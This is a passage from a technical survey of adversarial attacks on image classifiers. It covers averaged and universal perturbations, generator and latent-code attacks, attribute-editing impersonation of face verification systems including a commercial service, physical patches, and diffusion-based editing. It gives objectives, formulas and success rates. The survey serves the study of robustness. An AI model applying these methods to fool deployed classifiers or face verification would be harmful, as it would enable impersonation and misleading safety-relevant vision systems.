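Menn and colleagues then split each averaged perturbation along the outline of the object. The part inside the outline lowered accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. The part outside lowered it only to between 60.6% and 69.0%, although the background was the larger area. Without the noisy copies, making the background part five times stronger barely lowered accuracy further. It levelled off above 61%, while the object part brought it down to 11.3%.

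Within the object's outline, averaged perturbations from different attacks had cosine similarities of 0.43 to 0.64, compared with 0.13 to 0.31 when the perturbations came from a single network. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and near 0 for unrelated ones. Different attacks apparently converge on similar changes once the noise is gone.

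### Is the average still the attacker's perturbation?

Averaging preserves what the networks' perturbations have in common, even if it is a small part of each one. Suppose each perturbation has a private part of length 1, unrelated from one network to the next, and a shared part of length 0.1. The shared part makes up about 1% of the squared length. After averaging over 270 networks, the shared part still has length 0.1, but the private part has shrunk to 1/√270 ≈ 0.06. The shared part now makes up over 70% of the squared length, and taking signs restores the result to full strength. The lengths are invented, but they show how an average can be readable even if each perturbation is almost entirely noise. The 80.7% therefore doesn't measure how much of an ordinary perturbation is readable.

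Menn and colleagues reply that averaging adds no new information, as the high success rate shows. The success rate supports the claim that the part of the perturbations shared across networks can fool them. But the part specific to each network matters too, since the perturbation made for ResNet-50 reduced its accuracy to zero and the average did not. An attacker who has the target network has no reason to average, and would use the original, unreadable perturbation.

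An attacker without access to the target network has a reason to attack many other networks at once. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, computed targeted perturbations on up to 64 surrogate networks at once, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Success against unseen networks rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of surrogates, and the perturbations also became more readable. The average over 270 networks is therefore a reasonable model of a strong transfer attack, but a poor model of an attack on a single known network.

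Plain averaging did not work well for Liu and colleagues, however, because the gradients increasingly cancelled as they added networks, until the attack stalled. They had to use a method that favours directions shared by the networks' gradients. They suspect that the gradients of ordinary networks mostly lack meaning and point in random directions. The difference from Menn's result may come from the goal of the attack. The gradients of 270 networks can all weaken a shark that is already in the photo, but a ship can be added in many ways, so the gradients for adding one may differ more. Menn and colleagues saw the same cancellation when they tried to turn cars into snakes.

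### Masking compared with dimming

Dimming a photograph also gives a readable negative, but masking seems to be more selective. In a linear classifier without constant terms, dimming multiplies all class scores by the same factor, so their order stays the same. A change of five brightness levels that cuts accuracy to 13% therefore probably weakens some features more than others. The averages for small CIFAR-10 images fit this explanation, since they showed the shape of a car or bird but mainly the face of a dog.

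The human test can't distinguish masking from dimming, since people can recognise the shark either way. The strength test used random noise of equal size as its control, which is also a weak comparison because the noise has no shape. A better control would be a faint negative of the photo with the same change of five levels per pixel.

Menn and colleagues ruled out one artefact by turning off clipping. With clipping, a white pixel can only get darker, which by itself imprints a negative of the photo on the perturbation.

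The comparison between object and background has a different weakness, because it counts everything inside the object's outline as a human feature, including noise. A classifier trained to name objects relies mostly on the object's pixels, so even a completely unreadable perturbation should have most of its effect inside the outline. Menn and colleagues report the comparison only for averaged perturbations. Running it on single-network perturbations too would help separate the effect of location from that of readability.

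The agreement between attacks is also ambiguous, because averaging keeps whatever the networks share, including any non-robust features they have all learned. People's answers show that some of the shared content is readable, but not that the readable part is what fools the networks.

### Universal perturbations

A universal perturbation must work on thousands of photos, so it is computed by averaging over photos rather than networks. This tends to cancel anything specific to one photo, which might leave a more readable pattern.

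Park and colleagues magnified the patterns from targeted attacks on a ResNet-18 network and saw dog and cat heads, birds, mushrooms and the outlines of cars and trucks, each matching the target class. The perturbations for individual photos showed nothing recognisable.

They then looked for the parts of a universal pattern most responsible for its effect. They cut 64 random patches of 80 by 80 pixels from the pattern and tested each one separately, after adjusting for differences in strength. The patches that most often produced the target label also looked most like the target, which they call semantic locality. This is better evidence than the split along an object's outline because it links success to what a patch depicts, though the researchers themselves judged what the patches looked like.

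The patterns were also largely spatially invariant, meaning they still worked to some extent after Park and colleagues shifted them across the photo. Perturbations made for individual photos did no better than chance (10%) after a shift of more than eight pixels.

Readable patterns might be expected to carry more of the information that defines a class, but the mislabelled-dataset experiment gave the opposite result. A new classifier trained on universal perturbations reached only 23.2% on ordinary photos, against 74.5% for perturbations made photo by photo. Park and colleagues also varied the number of photos for which each pattern had to work:

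| Photos per pattern | Accuracy of the new classifier on ordinary photos |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% |
| 4 | 61.3% |
| 16 | 34.3% |
| 32 | 21.8% |
| 256 | 19.1% |

The patterns became clearly recognisable only at about 64 photos, by which point most of the useful information was gone. This is a problem for Menn and colleagues' suggestion that human features in the perturbations partly explain why the mislabelled dataset works. If the new classifier learned mainly from those features, it should have learned the most from the most readable perturbations.

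Universal patterns also transferred less well than ordinary perturbations when Park and colleagues computed both on the same network. In ensemble attacks, readability and transfer increase together, but this may be because adding surrogate models improves both.

A pattern that works across many photos is not necessarily readable either. In *Dominant Patterns*, Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021) searched, without setting a target class, for patterns that determine a network's output almost regardless of the photo underneath. For the network VGG19, they found a regular texture, limited to 10 brightness levels, that the network classified as "common iguana" with 100% confidence. When they added it to test photos, VGG19 gave 92.93% of them that label. Similar textures made VGG16 output "sock" and ResNet-152 output "theater curtain". Ye and colleagues describe the patterns as meaningless compared with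 natural images.

The content of such a pattern seems to depend more on the network than on the photos. When Ye and colleagues switched to another photo collection, the favoured classes stayed the same for VGG19 and ResNet-152 but changed for two other networks. In *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) found that universal perturbations changed labels about as often with either of two photo collections. It also made little difference whether they optimised the pixels directly or trained a generator to produce the pattern.

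### Buildings to people, cheese to the model

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, found patterns that appear readable to people but do not have the corresponding effect on the model. Their untargeted attack on the image half of CLIP searches for a single pattern that turns every image's vector as far as possible from its original direction, while changing each pixel by at most 12 brightness levels. Each step uses a few surrogate models from a pool of up to 64, favouring those that the pattern does not yet fool.

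Across eight datasets and nine unseen CLIP models, the average relative accuracy loss rose from 48.4% with one surrogate to 75.6% with the pool of 64. The patterns became clearer as the pool grew. Huang and colleagues thought many of them looked like buildings with scraps of nonsensical lettering. The masking effect can't explain this, since a universal pattern has no particular object to mask.

When they added a pattern to test photos, a CLIP model rarely gave labels that had anything to do with buildings:

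| Test images | Most frequent label after the attack |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten everyday classes) | ship (87.6%) |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ray (99.2%) |
| Traffic signs | snow or ice warning (76.0%) |
| Food | cheese plate (16.7%) |
| Scenes | cheese factory (30.7%) |

The model can only pick from the class names it is given, so it could not pick a building from a list of foods. But CIFAR-100 includes "house", "castle" and "skyscraper", and the model still picked the fish. Language models that use CLIP-like encoders came a little closer to what people see. One described an attacked photo of a mountain stream as a book cover with a river and a building, which at least fits the apparent lettering.

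The resemblance may come from the surrogates' training data. When Huang and colleagues used four encoders trained further on satellite and aerial pictures, the patterns looked like aerial imagery, whether they were optimised on aerial pictures or ordinary photos. The researchers speculate that building-like shapes are especially disruptive to encoders trained on web images, but the contents of those collections are too poorly documented to check. "Building-like" is also their own description, which they did not test with other people. The shape that people recognise may not be the concept that the perturbation adds for the model.

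### A mismatch in dimension

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation of why perturbations are usually unreadable. It defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% probability. If nearly all images in the "cat" set look like static, an attack that moves a dog photo to the nearest point in that set will usually add static.

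To sample the set, they start from random pixel noise and follow the gradient until the network's probability for the class passes the threshold. They then measure the dimension of many such samples, mainly with the participation ratio:

d = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

Here D is the number of pixel values and the λs are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. Three equal variances give d = 3, while variances of 10, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.04, because almost all the variation lies in one direction.

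| Network and images | Pixel values | Dimension of the network's class | Dimension of real photos of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, photos of scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

The ImageNet measurement used a threshold of 80%, and the CLIP measurement used a minimum similarity between image and text. For CLIP, the set for a meaningless string of letters had about the same dimension as the set for "a photo of a bedroom". Salvatore and colleagues call the gap exponential misalignment because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

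The two dimension columns measure slightly different things. The network's samples start as random noise, and if a small change is enough to pass the threshold, they keep nearly all of that noise and its high dimension. The real photos never went through this process. The human side of the comparison also comes from photo collections rather than from people's judgements. People still recognise a cat under light noise, so the set of images they would call cats is larger than the set of cat photos. These differences affect the size of the gap more than its existence, since the samples from standard networks look like pure noise.

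A simple model shows why high dimension makes attacks easy. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the squared distance between two random images averages 1/6 per value, or 512 in total for a CIFAR-10 image with D = 3,072 values. A set that extends in d directions can remove the distance along those directions, which leaves at least (D − d)/6. That is about 510 for d = 10 but only 2 for d = 3,060. The remaining distance is larger if the set does not extend far enough in its own directions. In simulations with ellipsoids, the total squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50 as d grew.

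Real networks follow the same trend. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional classes that lay farther from random starting points. Starting from real photos of other classes gave similar distances. The correlation does not show that lower dimension causes robustness, but Salvatore and colleagues see it as a problem for Ilyas's account, since robust networks compress the whole class instead of just ignoring particular features. The two accounts may be compatible, because a network that no longer responds to thousands of faint patterns should also accept fewer kinds of static.

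Even the most robust networks had an average dimension of about 250, far above that of real photos, and most of their samples still looked like noise. Only the classes with the lowest dimensions produced recognisable images. In a network that withstood attacks on 71% of test images, horses, dogs and deer emerged from random noise, in classes with dimensions of 140, 133 and 80. In a network that withstood attacks on only 43%, the classes had dimensions between 1,397 and 3,016, and none of the samples were recognisable.

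## Structure from generator networks and latent codes

Attackers use generative networks in two ways. Some train a new network to output the perturbation itself, within a pixel budget. Others take a trained image generator and search its latent codes for images that the classifier gets wrong. Only the second method starts from a model of what photographs look like. A perturbation network does not have to produce a convincing picture, so any structure in its output must come from something else.

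### Networks that output a perturbation

In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, Hayes and Danezis (2017) trained a network that turns 100 random numbers into a universal perturbation. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) did the same from a random pattern the size of an image. They also built a version that takes a photo and returns a perturbation made for it.

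In each training step the network outputs a raw pattern. The program scales the pattern to the budget, adds it to a photo, clips the result to the valid range and passes it to the attacked classifier. The gradient then flows back through the classifier, whose weights stay fixed, into the weights of the perturbation network. For an untargeted attack, Poursaeed and colleagues minimise

−log H(k(x′), y),

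where k(x′) is the classifier's list of probabilities for the attacked photo and H is the usual loss −log p(y). With the outer logarithm, raising H from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as raising it from 5 to 10, so training gains little from making wrong answers even more wrong. For a targeted attack they minimise log H(k(x′), t) instead.

The program multiplies the pattern by min(1, ε/‖δ‖), where ε is the budget and ‖δ‖ is the pattern's size before scaling. If the largest raw value is 40 levels and the budget is 10, every value shrinks to a quarter and the pattern keeps its shape. The gradient-sign step, by contrast, moves every pixel by the full ε.

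None of this rewards realism. When Poursaeed and colleagues added a GAN's discriminator loss, the attack performed worse. AdvGAN, a 2018 attack that does use a GAN, also keeps its perturbations small. Song and colleagues point out that this limit lets its designers assume the image's true class stays the same.

The type of limit placed on a perturbation affects what the pattern looks like. With a limit of 2,000 on the perturbation's overall length, one of Poursaeed's universal patterns contained a bird-like shape in the top left corner. With a limit of 10 levels per pixel value, the pattern spread over the whole image. Arithmetic explains much of this difference. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 photo, a length of 2,000 allows only about five levels per value. Concentrated in a sixteenth of the picture, it allows about 21, which is enough to draw a shape. Under a per-pixel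 limit, leaving some pixels unchanged doesn't allow larger changes elsewhere, so a pattern has to cover the whole image to use the full limit.

Within the 10-level limit, the generated patterns changed 80% to 84% of labels on three networks, compared with 78% to 79% for the iterative method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The researchers judged that the targeted patterns resembled their target classes. Universal patterns optimised directly on pixels also resemble their target classes, so the generator network is probably just another way of computing them. Its practical advantage is that, after training, it produces each perturbation in milliseconds.

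### Why the patterns follow object outlines

When a network takes the photo as input, its design and training both favor perturbations that follow the photo's content. Most later attacks use a network that shrinks the photo with a few layers of filters, processes it in six blocks and enlarges the result. The same small filters are applied at every position, so the output at each point depends on the surrounding part of the photo, and an edge in the photo tends to produce an edge in the perturbation. One set of weights must also work for about 1.2 million training photos, so the network can't store noise tailored to a single photo, as a pixel attack computes.

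The training loss probably adds to the effect. One influential attack, BIA, lowers the cosine similarity between a surrogate classifier's internal features for the original photo and for the attacked one. A classifier trained to name objects has many of its strongest features on the object, so changes there lower the similarity most.

Jeong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency*, split the activations of each block in these networks into two clusters and measured how well one cluster matched the true outline of the object. They divided the area shared by the cluster and the object by the total area the two covered. For BIA, this overlap was 36% in the first two blocks, 34% in the middle two and 30% in the last two. They describe the early blocks as preserving the object's shape and the last blocks as adding noise-like detail.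 So the outline is clearest in the early blocks, well before the network produces the perturbation that people would see.

### Steadying the early features

Jeong and colleagues suspected that perturbations transfer better when the network holds on to the outline. They trained two copies of it. The student learns by gradient descent, and the teacher's weights θ′ are a running average of the student's weights θ:

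θ′ ← 0.999·θ′ + 0.001·θ

Averaging over roughly the last thousand training steps smooths out quirks that come and go. An extra loss penalises the student whenever the cosine similarity between its features in the first two blocks and the teacher's falls below a threshold. The attacker then uses the teacher to produce perturbations, which takes no extra computation per photo.

They added this to six earlier attacks, listed in the table by acronym. "Variation" is the standard deviation of the outline overlap across the network's blocks, so a lower value means a steadier outline. The last column covers classifiers of bird species, car models and aircraft types.

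| Attack | Variation before and after | Gain in attack success on 21 unseen networks (points) | Extra loss of accuracy on birds, cars and aircraft (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | 2.77 → 1.51 | 8.55 | 15.12 |
| LTP | 2.59 → 2.98 | 8.47 | 9.15 |
| BIA | 2.82 → 2.06 | 1.47 | 3.96 |
| GAMA | 2.46 → 1.41 | 1.44 | 2.47 |
| FACL | 2.19 → 1.17 | 1.35 | 2.27 |
| PDCL | 2.08 → 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.85 |

The method helps, but the results in the table fit the explanation poorly. PDCL's outline steadied the most, yet its success hardly changed. Jeong and colleagues suggest that this is because PDCL's CLIP-based loss already dominates training. LTP had the second-largest gain in success, even though its outline became less steady. They also expected a shift from fine detail to coarse structure, but in LTP's last blocks the share of coarse structure fell from 0.95 to 0.75. They interpret this as restoring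 useful detail, which leaves the explanation compatible with a change in either direction.

CDA's gains came almost entirely from eleven convolutional networks, the same family as the surrogate. On ten networks of other designs, its success changed by about one point or less.

A test with BIA measured the effect of averaging with and without the extra loss, which matches early features. On the birds, cars and aircraft, averaging alone lowered the classifiers' accuracy from 51.1% to 48.5%, and adding the loss lowered it to 47.1%, so about two thirds of the gain came from averaging. On the unseen ImageNet networks, averaging alone weakened the attack, raising accuracy from 45.2% to 48.2%, and only the combination strengthened it, lowering accuracy to 44.1%.

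In an earlier version of the work, *Semantic Structure-Aware Generative Attacks for Enhanced Adversarial Transferability* (2025), the pictures looked about the same by automatic measures, with BIA's SSIM staying at 0.75 and its LPIPS at 0.49. The perturbation budget mattered far more than the method. With a budget of two brightness levels, the improved attack lowered accuracy on birds, cars and aircraft only from 90.9% to 89.9%, while with sixteen levels accuracy fell to 23.0%. "Semantic" in these papers refers to where the perturbation lies. Neither version includes a test of whether people could name anything in it.

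### Searching the code of a finished generator

The second use of a generator leaves its weights alone. The attacker has a generator G, a starting code z and a classifier f, and looks for a shift d that maximises

L(f(G(z + d)), y) − λ‖d‖²

The first term is the classifier's loss on the generated image, and the second keeps the new code close to the old one. To decide how to change the code, the attacker computes the slope of the loss for every pixel, as in a pixel attack, and then measures how well those slopes line up with the pattern that each number in the code controls.

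Suppose the loss has slopes of +0.4, −0.3, +0.2 and −0.2 with respect to the brightness of four neighbouring pixels. A pixel attack moves each pixel in its own best direction and raises the loss by 1.1 per unit of change. If changing a number in the latent code brightens all four pixels equally, the loss rises by only 0.1 because the slopes nearly cancel. Searching over the code therefore discards the part of the gradient that varies sharply between neighbouring pixels. The remaining gradient is smoother and weaker, so the attacker usually has to make larger changes, which people can see.

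Song and colleagues, who generated images from scratch, used a more elaborate objective. For a wrong label t and an intended class y, they minimised

−log f(t | x′) + λ₁·(1/m)·Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂·log c(y | x′),

where x′ = G(z, y) is the generated image and z⁰ is a random starting code of m numbers. The first term falls as the attacked classifier becomes more confident in t. The second charges nothing for moving a code number by up to ε and charges for any distance beyond that. Its main purpose is variety, because without it searches from different starting codes might all end at the same picture.

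The third term uses a second classifier c, trained alongside the GAN, to keep the image in class y. This works only if c and f make different mistakes, and Song and colleagues assumed that they do. *AT-GAN* (2019) adds that c can assign an image to class y even if it doesn't look realistic to people, so people still have to check the results.

Song and colleagues had five online workers label each image, with an "N/A" button for pictures that showed no valid digit or face. In the test on two classifiers with certified defences, every image had already been misclassified, so the "success rate" was the share of images that most workers put in the intended class. It was 86.6% for one classifier and 88.8% for the other. The defences guaranteed that perturbations within ε = 0.1 would succeed at most 35.0% and 5.8% of the time, respectively.

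Workers agreed with the label less often than average when the intended digit was a 1, for only 48.3% and 57.3% of the images, perhaps because there are few ways to vary a single stroke without drawing something else. When shown a generated image beside a real digit, workers identified the generated one 76.8% and 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They identified images from pixel attacks more often, 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, when those attacks were strong enough to match the generated images' success rates.

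Some later searches omit the human check. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* searches for latent codes without gradients by keeping the best ones, combining them and adding random changes. Its best version favours images for which the classifier gives similar scores to two labels. The classifier gave up to 35% of all generated digits and 75% of all generated CIFAR-10 images a label other than the class requested from the GAN. The paper states that people classify all of these mislabelled images correctly, which would cover about three million CIFAR-10 attacks, but it reports no test with people. If the GAN was asked for an aeroplane but drew something that looked like a bird, the label "bird" counted as a successful attack.

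### Editing one attribute at a time

When attackers search over the whole latent code, the outcome of the search determines what changes in the image. Attackers who want to choose the change themselves need a generator trained on images with attribute labels, such as "eyeglasses" or "pale skin".

In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues used Fader Networks, a kind of autoencoder for faces. During training, a second network is trained to predict the attributes from the encoder's code, and the encoder learns to remove the information it needs. The decoder must then take the attributes from a separate list of numbers, which can be adjusted like sliders. The attack keeps the code fixed and follows the gradient to change only these numbers.

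One attack used the gradient to set sliders for facial attributes, targeting a classifier that labels faces as male or female. Moving the eyeglasses slider reduced the classifier's accuracy to 52%, the age slider to 35% and the nose shape slider to 14%. Moving three sliders at once reduced it to between 1% and 3%. The worst of ten random slider settings still left accuracy at 81% to 96%, so using the gradient to choose the settings clearly matters.

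The result for noses is suspiciously strong. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that attributes cannot be perfectly separated, and a slider can also change whatever tends to accompany its attribute in the training photos. A slider labelled "nose shape" may also change other features that people use to judge whether a face is male or female, in which case the classifier's changed answer would sometimes be correct.

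*SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) took on a harder task, impersonation in face verification. (It is unrelated to SemAdv, Hosseini and Poovendran's attack that shifts hue and saturation.) A face verification system decides whether two photos show the same person by measuring the distance between their feature vectors. The attacker wants the system to accept an edited photo of one person as a specific other person. Qiu and colleagues tried 17 edits, mostly to expression and hair colour, on each of 1,280 faces. In their main comparison, they counted a face as a success if any of the 17 worked.

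First they used a single slider, which mixed the old and new attribute settings. It succeeded for 0.08% of the faces, or one in 1,280. Then they mixed the generator's internal features instead:

F* = β ⊙ F + (1 − β) ⊙ F_new

F and F_new are the features of the unedited and edited faces, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The attack chooses a separate weight between 0 and 1 for every position and channel, with a penalty that discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring positions. This version succeeded for 100% of the faces at a standard threshold and for 99.5% at a stricter one.

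The formula can also be written as F_new + β ⊙ (F − F_new), so β has no effect where the two sets of features agree. This is why an attack through hair colour mostly stays in the hair. Within the hair, thousands of weights are still free to vary, and the plain colour change almost never works. "Blonde hair" describes the visible edit, but the system seems to be fooled by how the features are mixed.

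Joshi's single-slider edits probably worked because they only had to move a face across one decision boundary. Changing someone's hair colour usually won't make their features match a chosen stranger's.

At the stricter threshold, edits to the mouth or eyebrows succeeded less than half the time, while edits to skin tone or the whole face succeeded more often. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the systems they attacked are more robust to changes in local shape than in colour. Based on the formula, a simpler explanation may be that a skin edit changes features across most of the face, which gives the attack more places to vary β.

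SemanticAdv also fooled Face++, a commercial face verification service, in 67.7% of attempts without querying it during the attack. An ordinary pixel attack succeeded 37.2% of the time. Editing an attribute first and then running the pixel attack raised that to 47.5%, so the edit alone accounts for about a third of the difference. When people compared attacked faces with real ones, they chose the attacked face as the more reasonable-looking in 39% of trials for SemanticAdv and 30% for the pixel attack. Attacked faces that looked as reasonable as real ones would be chosen 50% of the time.

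The same method can insert objects when it uses a map of labelled objects instead of facial attributes. In one street scene it added a car, and a network that labels every pixel then missed a nearby pedestrian. Qiu and colleagues show examples but give no success rate.

### Changing a generator's activations

Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, produced more kinds of change without attribute labels by perturbing the input and the activations in every layer of BigGAN, which can generate images of any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. At layer i they added pᵢ ⊙ σᵢ, where pᵢ is the perturbation and σᵢ is how much each activation normally varies, so that a given step is about as unusual for one activation as for another. They limited the total length of the pᵢ and gradually raised the limit until the classifier gave a randomly chosen target label.

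Early generator layers mostly control shapes and layout, and late ones control texture and edges. Many of the resulting changes are easy to describe. The classifier labelled a volcano a "goldfish" after the sky darkened, lava erupted and a rocky outcrop appeared. It labelled a Pomeranian dog an "American lobster" after the fur changed colour and the glints in the eyes and nose dulled. People would be unlikely to guess either target from these changes. The target is somewhat easier to guess for a mountain tent labelled a "Norwich terrier", because the attack added what Dunn and colleagues call "a suspiciously dog-shaped rock formation".

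They compared ordinary classifiers with ones trained to resist pixel attacks. The numbers below are average lengths of the successful perturbations, so a higher number means the classifier was harder to fool.

| Classifier | All layers | First six | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet50, robustly trained (Engstrom) | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
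| ResNet50, robustly trained ("Fast") | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |

Dunn and colleagues call training against pixel attacks "counterproductive", but their results support this only for coarse changes. When only the generator's first six layers were perturbed, the robust networks were fooled by perturbations about a third as long as those needed to fool ordinary networks. They were much harder to fool than ordinary networks when only the last six layers were perturbed, and over eight times as hard to fool as the ordinary ResNet50 when all layers could be perturbed.

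The perturbation lengths are only rough estimates, because the search doesn't find the shortest perturbation. Three of the classifiers needed longer perturbations when the attack could use all layers than when it could use only the middle six, and a perfect search would never do worse with more layers to choose from.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Labels used to train the generator | Changes it can make |
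|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | The whole code | Classes | Any variation within a class, in a new image |
| Joshi and colleagues | Attribute sliders | Facial attributes | The listed attributes |
| Qiu and colleagues | The mix of two sets of features | Facial attributes or object maps | The listed attributes or an inserted object, plus fine variation inside the edited area |
| Dunn and colleagues | Activations in any layer | Classes | Anything from layout to texture |

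### Features that work on any photo

The attacks described so far each look for a change that works on one picture. Casper and colleagues wanted features that would fool a classifier on many pictures, because such features reveal more about what the classifier has learned. They took the idea from butterflies whose wing "eyespots" startle predators. The spots work on many observers and are easy to describe.

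They also perturbed BigGAN's activations, in three ways. A patch attack generates a small square picture and pastes it into a photo, where it covers a sixteenth of the area. A region attack replaces a block of activations, so that part of a generated image changes. A generalized patch cuts out whatever a region attack altered most, in any shape, and pastes it into other photos. The objective is to minimise

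E[loss(C(A(x, δ, τ, l)), t)] + R

C is the attacked classifier and t is the target class. A produces the attacked image from a source photo x, the perturbation δ, a random distortion τ such as blur or rotation, and a random location l. E is the average over photos, distortions and locations. The attacker controls none of these, so only a feature that works across all of them lowers the loss.

R is what makes the feature describable:

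R = λ₁·TV + λ₂·(discriminator loss) + λ₃·entropy − λ₄·loss(C′(patch), t)

TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so minimising it reduces speckle. The other three terms disguise the patch as a realistic object from a class other than the target. The discriminator loss is low when BigGAN's discriminator classifies the patch as a real image. Entropy measures how widely a second classifier C′ spreads its probability across classes when given the patch alone. It is 0.69 when C′ splits its probability evenly between two classes and 0.33 when the split is 90 to 10, so lowering it makes the patch resemble one class more clearly. The last term, with its minus sign, favours patches for which C′ gives the target class a low probability. Casper and colleagues used robustly trained networks for C′ because these produced more interpretable features.

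Together, the terms favor a patch that looks like a real object of some class other than t but still makes the classifier output t. The researchers made 250 disguised patches with each of seven versions of the method and tested every patch on 100 photos. Pixel patches made without the generator or the disguise terms were the least effective. Pasting in a photo of the target class hardly worked, with an average confidence in the target of 0.24%, so the patches evidently use something other than the target's normal appearance.

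They also generated 100 patches, printed the ten best and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana, a toaster and a pair of jeans. Across the 90 photos, the average confidence in the target class was 31%, with a standard deviation of 32 points, so some patches worked well and many hardly worked at all. The average was still more than half of what the same patches achieved on screen.

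The disguised patches sometimes still show features of their target class. One patch for "pufferfish" clearly shows a crane but also has a pufferfish's colours and patterning, which may stand out more when the patch is small. Casper and colleagues note that the target's features are much easier to spot for someone who already knows what the target is. This matters for any test of readability, because viewers who know the target may see it in images where others would not.

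### Pasting in a traffic light

Even when people can describe an adversarial feature, it may not be what fools the classifier. The coloured circles that made a classifier label a bee as a fly, for example, might carry a faint pattern that causes the error. Casper and colleagues tested this by replacing the generated feature with a natural object. If a person can look at the circles, think of something similar and fool the classifier with a photo of it, the visible feature must account for at least some of the effect, because an ordinary photo contains no pattern optimised against the network.

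They chose a source class and a target class and generated features that worked across the source class, this time without the disguise terms. They then looked through the features for anything that resembled a real object. Circles in the features suggested a traffic light, and pasting one into a photo of a bee changed the network's output from "bee" at 55% to "fly" at 97%. In another case, blue areas in the features led them to paste blue objects into photos of Indian elephants, which the network then labeled as African elephants.

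For comparison, they generated images that only maximise the network's score for "fly" or "African elephant". They found little in these images that resembled a traffic light, and no extra blue. They suggest that their method does better on similar classes because it searches for what turns a bee into a fly, whereas most of what the network associates with flies may also apply to bees.

The bee example shows that such an interpretation can be right, but not how often. For most pairs of classes, the researchers tried up to ten natural objects, pasted them into 50 photos of the source class and displayed the six photos with the largest increase in confidence. They don't report an average over all 50 or a comparison with objects chosen at random. The network's confidence in "bee" was only 55% to begin with, so an unrelated object might also have shifted the classification towards "fly". Casper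 and colleagues call the evaluation a proof of concept.

Even so, an interpretation must do more than describe a perturbation well to pass this test. The building-like patterns that Huang and colleagues found for CLIP would be well suited to it. If pasting real buildings into photos had no similar effect, the resemblance would be a poor guide to how the attack works.

In the 2022 version, a person still had to look through the features and pick the object. Casper and two colleagues automated that step later that year.

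### Lost faces, narrow subjects and changed classes

Real attackers often have to start from a particular photo, a problem most of these attacks avoid. Song and Dunn attacked generated images, whose codes are known, but a given photo may have no code that reproduces it exactly. If a reconstructed face differs slightly from the original, that difference alone can cause an error or make the face stop looking like the same person. Qiu and colleagues reduced the difference by searching for an altered input that the generator would turn into the original photo, then starting the edit from that input.

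GANs also do best on narrow subjects. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) lists faces, vehicles and animals as domains where GANs produce sharp, high-resolution images. The attribute edits relied on CelebA, a large collection of face photos with attribute labels, and nothing comparable exists for most of ImageNet's classes. BigGAN covers every ImageNet class, but Casper and colleagues say the generator's quality ultimately limits their attack.

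A large enough change can also alter the true class, as in Song's digit 1. A heavier penalty on d helps, but moving the same distance in the latent code can change a shade in one direction and the object itself in another. Dunn and colleagues had a person look at the images and excluded those that no longer showed the original class. Any success rate for a latent search depends on such a check, which is one reason these rates are hard to compare between papers.

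GAN searches are now uncommon, although the evolutionary attack dates from 2025. Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs because they generate a far wider range of subjects and can follow a text description instead of a fixed list of attributes.

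## Attacks that steer or edit with diffusion models

A diffusion model builds an image in many small steps, so an attacker can change the starting point or intervene during those steps. An editing attack turns a real photo into a noisy latent code, adjusts the code until a surrogate classifier errs, and regenerates the photo from it. A steering attack usually starts from random noise and adds a gradient from the classifier as the model generates the image. Most of these attacks use Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model that denoises an autoencoder's codes instead of pixels.

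### Turning a photo back into noise

Ordinary diffusion sampling adds a little fresh noise at every step, so one starting code can lead to many images. Editing attacks need a sampler that always gives the same image for the same code, and most use one called DDIM. Let zₜ be the code at noise level t, and n̂ the noise that the network predicts in it. One DDIM step is

ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · n̂) / √aₜ

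zₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ · ẑ₀ + √(1 − aₜ₋₁) · n̂

Here ẑ₀ is an estimate of the finished code, obtained by removing all the predicted noise at once. The step then adds the same noise back at a slightly lower level.

Inversion applies the same formulas in reverse, from the photo's code z₀ up to a very noisy code z_T, as Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*. The result is only approximate because each step should use the prediction n̂ for zₜ, but zₜ has not been computed yet, so inversion uses the prediction for zₜ₋₁ instead.

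With invented values aₜ₋₁ = 0.64 and aₜ = 0.36, if a single number in the code is zₜ₋₁ = 1.000 and the predicted noise is 0.50, inversion gives zₜ = 0.925. Reversing the step with the same prediction returns exactly 1.000, but a prediction of 0.52 returns 0.991. Such errors can add up over dozens of steps. Even after Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the diffusion model to reproduce each photo, the reconstructions without any attack had an SSIM of only 0.85.

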